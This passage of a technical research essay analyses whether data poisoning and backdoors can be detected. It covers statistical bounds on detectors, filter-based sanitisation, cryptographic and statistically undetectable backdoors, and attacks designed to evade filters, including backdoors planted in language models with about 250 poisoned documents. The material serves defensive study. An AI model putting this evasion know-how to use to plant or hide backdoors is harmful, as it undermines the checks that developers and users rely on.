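Scores near chance, even from many detectors, show only that those detectors, at those settings, could not separate the poisoned data from the clean data. Another detector might succeed, because every detector reduces the data to a score and may discard the information that distinguishes the two. For example, a detector that processes each channel separately discards the relations between channels that exposed the changes in Pinet and colleagues' artificial series.

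A claim about all detectors has to start from the data itself.

### A limit on every detector

The total variation distance, d, measures how different two probability distributions are. For any set of possible readings, the probability that a poisoned reading falls in the set may differ from the probability that a clean one does, and d is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It is 0 if clean and poisoned readings have the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap.

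A detector with a fixed threshold flags one such set of readings, so its true positive rate minus its false positive rate cannot exceed d. If d is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 25% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%. To catch 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, d must be at least 0.89.

The limit on the AUC follows from the shape of the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (y) against the false positive rate (x) as the threshold falls. The AUC is the area under this curve. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1 and cannot rise above the line y = x + d. That line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 − d and an area of (1 − d)²/2. So for every detector,

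AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves this for detectors of AI-written text, but the proof works for any two distributions. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives the same formula by integrating under the line. No formula using only d can be tighter, because some pairs of distributions reach the limit exactly.

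Rearranging the formula shows what a measured AUC implies about the data:

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.80, about what GDN reached for BackTime on one set of transformer data, implies that d is at least 0.37. An AUC of 0.53 implies only that d is at least 0.03, and an AUC of 0.5 implies nothing, because d is never below 0 anyway. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

A measured AUC never gives an upper limit on d. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5 even if the attacker has set every altered reading to a million cars. The detector in the earlier example also had an AUC of 0.5 but caught half the poison with no false alarms, which in a large sample would show that d is at least 0.5. Testers could therefore report the largest gap between the true and false positive rates along with the AUC. They should choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure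 the gap on another, because the best threshold in a small sample partly reflects luck.

Estimating d directly is, as Sadasivan and colleagues put it, "extremely challenging" for text because the number of possible passages is enormous. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of sequences of words. Merging words can hide a difference but cannot create one, so apart from sampling error, the result is again only a lower limit on d.

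### How weak signals add up

The value of d also depends on what the detector judges. It can be tiny for a single reading and close to 1 for a whole file.

Suppose clean readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, and an attacker raises some of them by 0.1 standard deviations. For a single reading, d is 0.04, and the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.528. Now suppose an inspector knows which readings an attacker would have raised and averages them. The average of n readings has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the same shift becomes easier to see as n grows:

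| Readings averaged | Shift, in standard errors | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.528 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.638 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.760 | 9.2% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.921 | 37.2% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.999 | 98.4% |

Here the AUC is the probability that a poisoned file has a higher average than a clean one. With 2,000 altered readings, the inspector would almost always be right about the file, despite doing hardly better than guessing on any one reading.

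The same thing happens with other distributions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between two samples of n independent items approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Its argument gives a distance of at least 1 − 2exp(−nd²/2), where d is the distance for one item. For d = 0.04 and n = 2,000, this lower bound is about 0.6. The exact value for the normal distributions in the table is 0.97, but the bound holds for any pair of distributions.

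Two thousand altered readings is a small number for a forecasting attack. BackTime alters about 550,000 readings in PEMS03 if its stretches never overlap. But real readings are not independent. If 2,000 consecutive readings had an autocorrelation of 0.8, their average would be only as precise as an average of about 220 independent readings, and the shift would be 1.5 standard errors instead of 4.5. The inspector also has to know the direction of each change, because raised and lowered readings cancel in a plain average.

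Published AUCs for attacks on forecasting models measure how well a detector ranks individual time steps or windows. Even when that score is near 0.5, a method that pools evidence across the whole file, such as Obioma and colleagues' search for repeated target patterns, could still detect with near certainty that the file is poisoned.

### What changes when the places are unknown

A real inspector does not know which readings to average. Suppose the attacker has raised 2,000 readings out of 100,000, again by 0.1 standard deviations. The average of the whole file rises by only 0.002 standard deviations, or 0.6 standard errors. To get back to 4.5 standard errors with the same share of altered readings, the inspector would need 5 million readings, 100,000 of them altered.

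A better calculation would not help much. If the attacker picks the places at random, the total variation distance between a clean and a poisoned file is at most 0.35, by a standard inequality for mixtures of this kind, so no test of the whole file can have an AUC above 0.79. Keeping the places secret therefore does protect the attacker in this example.

Larger changes in fewer places are easier to find. Suppose the attacker raises 100 of the 100,000 readings by four standard deviations. The average moves by only 1.3 standard errors, but about 53 readings would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, compared with about three in a clean file. A statistic called higher criticism measures this kind of excess. It is the largest difference, across thresholds, between the share of readings beyond the threshold and the share expected in clean data, measured in standard errors.

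Donoho and Jin introduced the method in 2004 in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) explains that the inspector does not need to know how many readings were changed or by how much. In very large samples, the method still succeeds wherever the best possible test would. Cai and Wu (2012) extended this result well beyond normal distributions in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*.

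The basic method requires the distribution of clean readings, which nobody knows exactly for traffic. But real attackers do not scatter single poisoned readings at random, so an inspector who guesses the structure of the poison, such as BackTime's repeated target pattern, regains some of the advantage of knowing where the poison is.

### Security against every observer

People who study hidden messages have long defined security in a way that covers all detectors at once. Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) describes a prisoner who sends messages past a warden, who has to decide whether they are innocent or carry hidden text.

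Cachin uses relative entropy to measure how much innocent and altered messages differ. It is the average of log₂(P/Q) over innocent messages, where P is a message's probability among innocent messages and Q is its probability among altered ones. A system is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε bits, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Processing the messages cannot increase the relative entropy, so ε limits how well any warden can tell the two kinds apart. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a share 2^(−ε) of the altered messages.

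The shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a relative entropy of 0.0072 bits per reading, so an inspector who judges a single reading and never raises a false alarm would miss an altered one at least 99.5% of the time. Relative entropy adds up over independent readings, so 2,000 altered readings in positions the inspector knows give 14.4 bits. The guaranteed miss rate then falls to about 0.005%, which gives the attacker almost no protection.

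This kind of guarantee needs an accurate model of innocent data. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted to look like random bits. It is perfectly secure if prisoners normally send random bits, but no warden would let them do that. The model also has to include whatever else the observer knows, such as the weather, because a dip in traffic that is ordinary in heavy rain may be suspicious on a dry day.

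To prove that poisoned traffic data is secure in Cachin's sense, an attacker would need to know the probability distribution of real traffic. Running a detector does not require this, but a score near chance shows only that this detector could not distinguish the poisoned data from real data.

### Training a detector on the poison itself

Unlike USAD and GDN, a detector can also learn from the poison. Researchers who plant it themselves have both versions of the data and can train a detector on the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to do this for any two samples:

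1. Label the examples from one sample 0 and those from the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of guessing, which is 50% with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n test examples.

The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2, so an accuracy of 60% on a large test set shows that d is at least 0.2.

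Detecting a weak difference takes a large test set. For readings shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, d is 0.04, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 52% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test a 35% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 test examples and a 99% chance with 10,000. But examples set aside for testing can't be used for training, and flexible classifiers need a lot of training data to learn subtle patterns.

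Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the classifier is. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. A good classifier's odds that an example is poisoned are proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the example is under the poisoned distribution than under the clean one. When both distributions are known exactly, no test is more powerful than one based on this ratio. A well-trained classifier approximates that test without a formula for either distribution.

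In the second step, the tester should split a time series by time, with a gap between the parts, rather than shuffle its windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their rows, so shuffling would put nearly identical windows in both parts, and the classifier could score well by memorising them. The clean examples should be the same moments before the attacker altered them. Otherwise the classifier might learn which moments the attacker prefers.

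If a strong classifier trained on thousands of poisoned windows still scored 50%, its score would be much better evidence of stealth than a near-chance score from USAD, although it would still not set an upper limit on d. A high score would show that the poison leaves a trace, but not that a defender could find it, because the defender has no labelled examples of the poison.

### Detection without knowing the attack

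Even a d close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect the poison. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a detector that decides whether a training set contains any poison. The detector has the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real defender has, but no information about the attack.

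Suppose each clean example is a number picked at random from a trillion possibilities. The attacker secretly lists a billion of these numbers and picks every poisoned example from the list. For a single example, d is 0.999, and anyone who had the list could easily recognise the poison. To everyone else, the poisoned examples look like ordinary random numbers unless the same number comes up suspiciously often, which is unlikely in a file of 10,000 examples. Pichler and colleagues' proof implies that for every detector, there is some list that makes it wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This minimum error rate rises to 50% as the number of possible examples grows without limit.

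They calculate how large a training set would have to be before any detector could keep its error rate to 10% against every attack with a d of at least 0.999. The minimum is about 10 examples for a small data set of iris flowers, a billion for Adult (a larger table of personal records), and 10^3697 for the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10. A window of traffic data from 358 sensors also has an enormous number of possible values, so the minimum for traffic would also be impossibly large.

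The theorem describes the worst case, in which one detector must work for every clean distribution and against every possible attack, including changes that would not plant a working backdoor. It also assumes that examples are independent, but overlapping traffic windows are not. The same paper proves that comparing how often each example occurs is enough when there are few possible examples and plenty of data. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings, but only if the defender assumes something about the attack or the data. The theorem also applies to inspecting trained models, because a detector that has only the model has even less information than one that has the data.

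They also built a small example in which the backdoor works. The detector projects each data point onto one fixed direction and checks whether the projections still have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction moves half of the 150 points and flips their labels in a way that leaves this distribution unchanged. The detector finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24), but the classifier's decision boundary changes.

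The theorem offers little support for the claim that a particular attack is stealthy. It shows that for every detector there is some attack it misses, but calling one attack undetectable requires showing that every detector misses that same attack.

### Backdoors that resemble natural patterns

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether poisoned data differs in kind from natural data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection without changing the labels. Models trained on this collection tended to label any picture with a hat added as a cat. A collection that happened to contain many cats in hats could have the same effect. Attackers may not even need to change the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered data label it "tennis ball".

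This argument rests on examples and concerns training data, mainly for image classifiers, but it extends easily to traffic data. Suppose traffic counts near a stadium dip in the last minutes of a match and then surge. A forecaster that learns to predict a surge after such a dip has learned a real pattern, but an attacker could plant the same pattern. The file itself may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases, although a separate record of the traffic could.

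Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make an assumption. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more example that contains it changes the model's predictions the most. They prove that if this holds, and a linear formula can predict well enough how each training example affects the model, the poisoned examples are the solution to a certain optimisation problem. They solve it approximately, after training 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

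In one experiment, removing the examples with the highest scores raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. Two older defences that look for outliers inside the network left accuracy on triggered images at about 20%, though another older defence did as well as the new method. The assumption can also fail. When one attack poisoned 5% of the examples, adding a few more poisoned examples hardly changed the models, and the AUC of the researchers' measure of feature strength was only 0.61. Training on smaller random subsets raised the AUC to 0.99.

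Other guarantees depend on different assumptions. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that its method will detect poisoned examples whose trigger exceeds a certain size. It assumes that adding random noise to a triggered input makes the model less confident in the attacker's chosen answer.

### Cryptographic backdoors

The strongest claims of undetectability concern models and assume that the attacker trains them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

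In one version, the company adds a hidden check based on digital signatures. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, it cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from an honest one. Another version stays hidden even when the bank can inspect all the model's parameters and the training data. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data but secretly chooses the algorithm's random numbers. For certain simple networks, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honest one, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

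An inspector with unlimited computing power might still find Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors. But for a class of deep networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, so no detector, however powerful, can do much better than guessing. This proof about how the models are made gives an upper limit on d, which no detector score can provide. The construction requires a fixed random first layer that greatly compresses the input, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

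Neither result shows that poisoned data can be undetectable, because the training data in these constructions is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data would "likely fail to be undetectable", because some existing defences work. They also discuss ways to limit the harm without finding the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the training algorithm, or add noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. The noise helps only if the customer knows roughly how large those changes are.

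Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this kind of secrecy is impossible when the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers enters the training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor. Kaneko also tested learnable and hard-to-learn rules on four language models. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn.

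Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a file contains poison. It also does not directly cover attacks like BackTime, in which the false readings serve as both inputs and answers. The defender also needs examples marked as triggered or not, which someone inspecting a suspicious traffic file does not have.

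## Why are anomaly filters weak defences against data poisoning?

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training, usually with an anomaly detector. The defender scores every example, discards the few per cent with the highest scores and trains the model on the rest. This is in one respect easier than proving that a file contains poison, because a filter can be wrong about most of what it discards and still protect the model, as long as too little poison remains to do harm.

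Anomaly filters rely on an assumption described in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Poison that resembles clean data should hardly change the model, so an attacker has to use examples that differ from the clean ones to do damage. If this assumption holds, removing everything far from the clean data also removes everything harmful.

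### Why harm and distance can come apart

Suppose a model uses the count at one traffic sensor to predict the count at the next sensor on the same road. Each pair of counts is a point on a plot, with the first sensor's count on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The clean data has 100 points, 20 each at first counts of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The second count equals the first on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cars around that average, so the best straight line has a slope of 1.

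An attacker now adds 20 points. Ten have a first count of 120 and a second count of 135, and ten have a first count of 80 and a second count of 65. Each lies 15 cars from the line, and about 13 of the clean points lie further away than that. But the errors of the clean points roughly cancel out, while all 20 poisoned points tilt the line the same way. The change in slope is the sum of each added point's horizontal distance from the centre times its vertical error, divided by the sum of all the squared horizontal distances:

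(20 × 20 × 15) / (20,000 + 8,000) = 0.21.

The slope rises to 1.21, and the forecast for a first count of 120 rises from 120 to 124.

A defender who has only the poisoned data will measure distances from the tilted line. The poisoned points are all less than 11 cars from it, and about 31 of the clean points are further away. Even if the defender knew the attacker had added exactly 20 points and discarded the 20 that fitted worst, the discarded points would probably all be clean. Most of them would also have been pulling the line back towards its true slope, so a line fitted without them would probably tilt even more.

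A filter that measures distance from the centre of the data can also remove harmless points. If both sensors count 200 cars on the day of a festival, the filter would remove that point first because it is far from all the others, even though it lies on the true line.

### Sensitive filters and coarse filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters against attacks designed to get past them. The attacks aimed to reduce a model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor, and the models were linear classifiers that sort examples into two classes.

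| Filter | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from that average in the direction that separates the two classes |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that the data's main directions of variation describe badly |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Some of these filters overfit, so a few examples can change what they treat as normal. This is clearest with the k-NN filter. If several poisoned examples sit close together, each has near neighbours and gets a low anomaly score, even when the whole group is far from the clean data. A tight group can also weaken the loss filter, because the model is more likely to fit those examples, and the SVD filter, because the group can become one of the main directions of variation.

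The L2 and slab filters underfit. They reduce each class to its average, which a few poisoned examples can hardly move, so grouping the poisoned examples together does not help them evade the filters. But such a simple description leaves a large region that counts as normal, and the attacker can search that region for the places where poison does the most damage.

Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier and under some conditions on the filter, grouping the poison does not weaken the attack. In other cases, an attacker might have to accept a weaker attack to pass both kinds of filter.

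In the experiments, the poison was 3% of the size of the clean data and the filters discarded 5% of each class, so they could have removed all the poison. On a set of 4,137 Enron emails, about 124 poisoned examples raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers ran the five filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error rate against all of them.

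The attacker in these tests had large advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The results also varied a lot between data sets. One of the attacks raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but had almost no effect on handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters together protect these digits against any attack that uses so little poison. The assumption behind sanitisation therefore holds for some data, particularly where the classes are far apart.

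### Poison that scatters like clean data

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) studies an attack that makes an image classifier mislabel one particular picture. The attacker slightly alters some training images but leaves their labels correct. The attacker chooses the alterations so that, together, they push the model's parameters in the direction that training on the picture with its false label would have pushed them. The attack does not require an altered image to lie far from the others in its class.

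The researchers tried an outlier filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training pictures in each of ten classes. The attacker had altered 2,000 pictures, all in one class, which poisoned 40% of it.

| Share of the class removed | Poisoned, by filter | Poisoned, at random | Clean, by filter | Clean, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 | 300 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 | 600 |

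The filter did better than chance. The 500 pictures it removed included 248 poisoned ones, averaged over six runs, while a random choice of 500 would typically include about 190 to 210. If the scores follow normal distributions, the filter's AUC was about 0.56. But removing those 500 pictures, 10% of the class, left 1,752 poisoned pictures in place. Geiping and colleagues found that the attack worked 90% of the time with only 500 poisoned pictures. In a test on the much larger ImageNet collection, it still worked in all five runs after they removed half of the training data at random.

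A filter would not need to find all of this poison, however. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for the smallest group of poisoned pictures responsible for the attack's success. When the victim trained a model from scratch, only 8% of 500 poisoned pictures mattered, or about 40. (When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing model, about 90% mattered.)

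The usual signs of an outlier did not pick out those 40 pictures. Discarding the pictures that the model fitted worst, or was least confident about, removed mostly clean ones. Yang and colleagues found that the harmful pictures became isolated in their gradients, which describe how each example changes the model's parameters during training. Their defence still looks for outliers, but it uses this measure, which is closely tied to the harm. It drops isolated examples as training goes on, and it greatly reduced the success of several attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

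### Filtering on learned features

Another group of filters examines a trained network's internal representation of each example, a list of numbers from one of its later layers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed an influential version for image classifiers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the representations of all the images with a given label.
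3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Discard the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and train a new network.

The trigger is a strong clue to the false label, so the network amplifies it in its representations. The poison stood out clearly there, but the researchers could not detect it when they applied the same calculation to the raw pixels. As few as 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 could create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The filter removed many of the poisoned pictures, and often all of them. After retraining, images with the trigger fooled the network at most about one percentage point more often than they fooled a network trained on clean data.

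Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction and ε is the share of poison. The guarantee requires the averages to be 11σ apart at 5% poison and 24σ apart at 1%. It therefore gets weaker as the poison gets rarer, although the method can still succeed at smaller distances.

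How well a filter separates poisoned from clean data also depends on how the attack works. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the filter was given the class containing the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images in it. For most pairs of classes, it caught none of the poisoned images, although flagging 135 at random would have caught about 15. In the best case, it caught almost half of them.

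Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then designed two attacks specifically to prevent the separation. They discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that its representation of a poisoned picture also reflects what the picture shows. The poisoned pictures then end up scattered among the clean ones. The researchers tested four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures, and measured the share of these that each filter removed:

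| Filter | Six earlier attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE filtered the data and the model was retrained, the earlier attacks worked at most 8% of the time, while the two new ones worked 69% and 95% of the time. Under the new attacks, poisoned and clean representations still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used the correct labels to find the boundary that best separated them, but a defender does not have those labels.

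### A filter for clean-looking poison

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a filter for collections of images with text, based on the features that poison must keep in order to work. A small set of poisoned examples has to push the model towards the same behaviour, so the examples probably have something in common. The filter looks for recurring phrases, examples whose images resemble one group while their texts resemble another, and phrases whose removal makes an example's text fit better with the texts of similar images. It then removes examples that rank high on several of these measures.

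TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data across 19 attacks. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, 13 of the 19 attacks worked at most 1% of the time, although one of those had hardly worked even without filtering.

These results are much better than those of the older filters, and they are evidence that clean-looking poison doesn't always pass. But a filter with a high average can still fail against particular attacks. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. TraceGuard also missed the poison from another attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poisoning rates below 5% that the researchers tried.

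TraceGuard also removes data when there is no attack. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free collections from a single source, and 20% in one that mixed several sources. Ordinary captions repeat phrases too, so shared features are weak evidence of tampering. A developer who used the filter on every data set would lose clean data each time, whether or not anyone had poisoned the set.

### When the filter learns from poisoned data

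A defender usually has to fit the filter to the suspect data, as Koh and colleagues assumed, so the poison can distort the filter. If poison makes up a share ε of the data and lies at a distance D from the clean average, it moves the average by εD. Poison ten standard deviations away moves it by 0.3 standard deviations when it makes up 3% of the data, and by 3 when it makes up 30%. A little poison therefore barely changes the coarse filters, but a lot can distort them badly.

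Koh and colleagues measured how much more damage an attack does when it accounts for how the poison will shift the filter. They used handwritten digits, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. An attack planned around the filter's original settings raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that also accounted for the shift raised it by 7.5 points.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, a task close to forecasting. They used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The attacker can adjust the attack between maximum damage and maximum stealth, but does not know which defence the victim uses. They tested the attack against three established defences. TRIM repeatedly keeps the examples that fit the model best, Huber regression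 gives less weight to large errors, and SEVER removes examples with unusual gradients.

At the stealthiest setting, most of these defences left the model worse than no defence. In a simple two-dimensional example, the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, but it still began to fail when these made up about 24% of the data. They explain that once the poison has shifted the model far enough, clean points fit it no better than poisoned ones, which matches what happened with the two traffic sensors.

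Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that removes points that fall outside the range the model predicts for them. Poison that disagrees with the clean data widens this range, so BayesClean removes points less readily as the poison increases. It did better than most of the other defences when poison made up more than 20% to 30% of the data, even against stealthy attacks. It also does not need an estimate of how much poison there is, as most of the others do.

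Few attackers could supply a quarter of a training set, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is realistic for sensor data, because many devices from one supplier share the same security flaws. A filter fitted to a traffic file that BackTime had altered would also be trained on a lot of poisoned data.

Learning from poisoned data can help detection. Spectral signatures depend on it, because the network learns to amplify the trigger only if the poison is in its training data.

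### How many clean documents a filter removes

Filters face a different problem when poison is extremely rare. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

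The amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the standard runs, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were equally long, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% that caught all 250 poisoned documents would give these results:

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Documents | Clean documents removed | Clean removed per poisoned one |
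|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7.1 million | 71,000 | 290 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24 million | 240,000 | 950 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83 million | 830,000 | 3,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155 million | 1.55 million | 6,200 |

If the filter caught only half of the poison, the figures in the last column would double. At the largest size, the filter would need a false positive rate of 1.6 in a million to remove no more clean documents than poisoned ones.

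How much harm a filter does by flagging 1% of documents depends on what the developer does with them. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 14 years of full-time work for the largest collection. The developer could delete them instead, and losing 1% of the text might hardly affect the model. But because the filter removes unusual text, the losses would probably be concentrated in rare subjects and uncommon ways of writing. Li and colleagues similarly note that TraceGuard could change the make-up of a collection by removing more from some sources than from others.

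The poison in this experiment would probably have been easy to filter, because each document contained hundreds of random tokens. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Text that switches languages is much more common on the web than random tokens, so a filter would have more trouble telling that poison from harmless documents.

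The rarity of poisoned data is much less of a problem in forecasting, because the BackTime attack alters so many time steps that even a weak detector can raise more correct alarms than false ones. The difficulty there is telling the poison apart from clean data.

### What filters cost the attacker

The usual reply is that filters still stop careless attacks and make careful ones harder. There is good evidence that they stop careless attacks. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past their filters, and SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from six well-known backdoor attacks while removing only 0.2% of the clean images. Even a crude filter is useful because it limits how far the poison can be from the clean data. Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential because without any such limit an attacker could change the model at will.

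The second part has support too, but how much the attack's success rate falls varies. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary attack that blends a faint pattern into the images worked 89% of the time with no filter, and the version designed to evade filters worked 76.5% of the time. Making the evasion stronger reduced this to 56.5%. The attacker also could not recover the lost success just by adding more poison, because both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

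Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could hide most of their poison from it, but sometimes this greatly weakened the attack. One version of BadCLIP++ reduced the share of poison that the filter caught to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 87% to 8%. A modified text-based attack did better. The filter caught only 13% of its poison, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

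An attacker can also respond to a filter by supplying more poisoned documents. If 250 must survive and each is equally likely to be caught, a filter that catches 12% of them raises the number needed to about 285. A filter that catches 98.4%, TraceGuard's average on images and text, raises it to about 15,600. That many would be very hard to place on websites by hand, and so many similar documents might attract attention. But the number may not be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can publish pages automatically, since it would still be only one in every 10,000 documents in the largest collection.

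Filters can also do harm if a developer relies on them too heavily. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn of a false sense of security and show that a filter can damage the model it is meant to protect. In forecasting, the filters that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to remove whole training windows have so far given little protection, even against attackers who had not planned for them.

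## Does the same problem arise with other data that people cannot check by reading?

Anomaly detectors also replace human readers when the training data consists of program files, which hardly anyone can check by reading. Text is different because a person can understand every line of a training set and still not foresee what a model will learn from it.

### Malware classifiers

A malware classifier learns to tell harmful programs from harmless ones, usually from a list of numbers that describes each file, called a feature vector. Security companies train on tens to hundreds of millions of files, many of them submitted by the public. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) write that these files are hard to screen because there are so many of them and because the work requires specialised staff and tools. At one minute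 per file, one person working full-time would need about 900 years to check 100 million files.

The researchers added a trigger to 6,000 harmless files in a training set of about 600,000 and left the labels correct. A classifier trained on this data tends to associate the trigger with harmless programs, so it fails to detect malware that contains the trigger. A simple version of the trigger used rare values, while a blended version placed the altered files among many similar harmless ones.

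They then tried three filters, using only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier: an isolation forest, HDBSCAN, and Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. HDBSCAN looks for dense clusters. The table shows the share of the poisoned files and of the roughly 300,000 clean harmless files that each filter removed, for a classifier built from decision trees.

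| Filter | Simple trigger, poisoned | Simple trigger, clean | Blended trigger, poisoned | Blended trigger, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 100% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

The isolation forest did perfectly on the simple trigger, which serves as a positive control. With the same settings, it did hardly better than chance on the blended trigger, which is good evidence that the blended trigger evaded it. But the blended attack was also weaker. Before any filtering, the classifier missed only 17% of the malware that carried the blended trigger, compared with 41% for the simple one.

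The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of trigger. When Severi and colleagues ran the isolation forest on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poison. A tester who ran only that version would probably have concluded that even the simple trigger was well hidden.

### False labels from antivirus software

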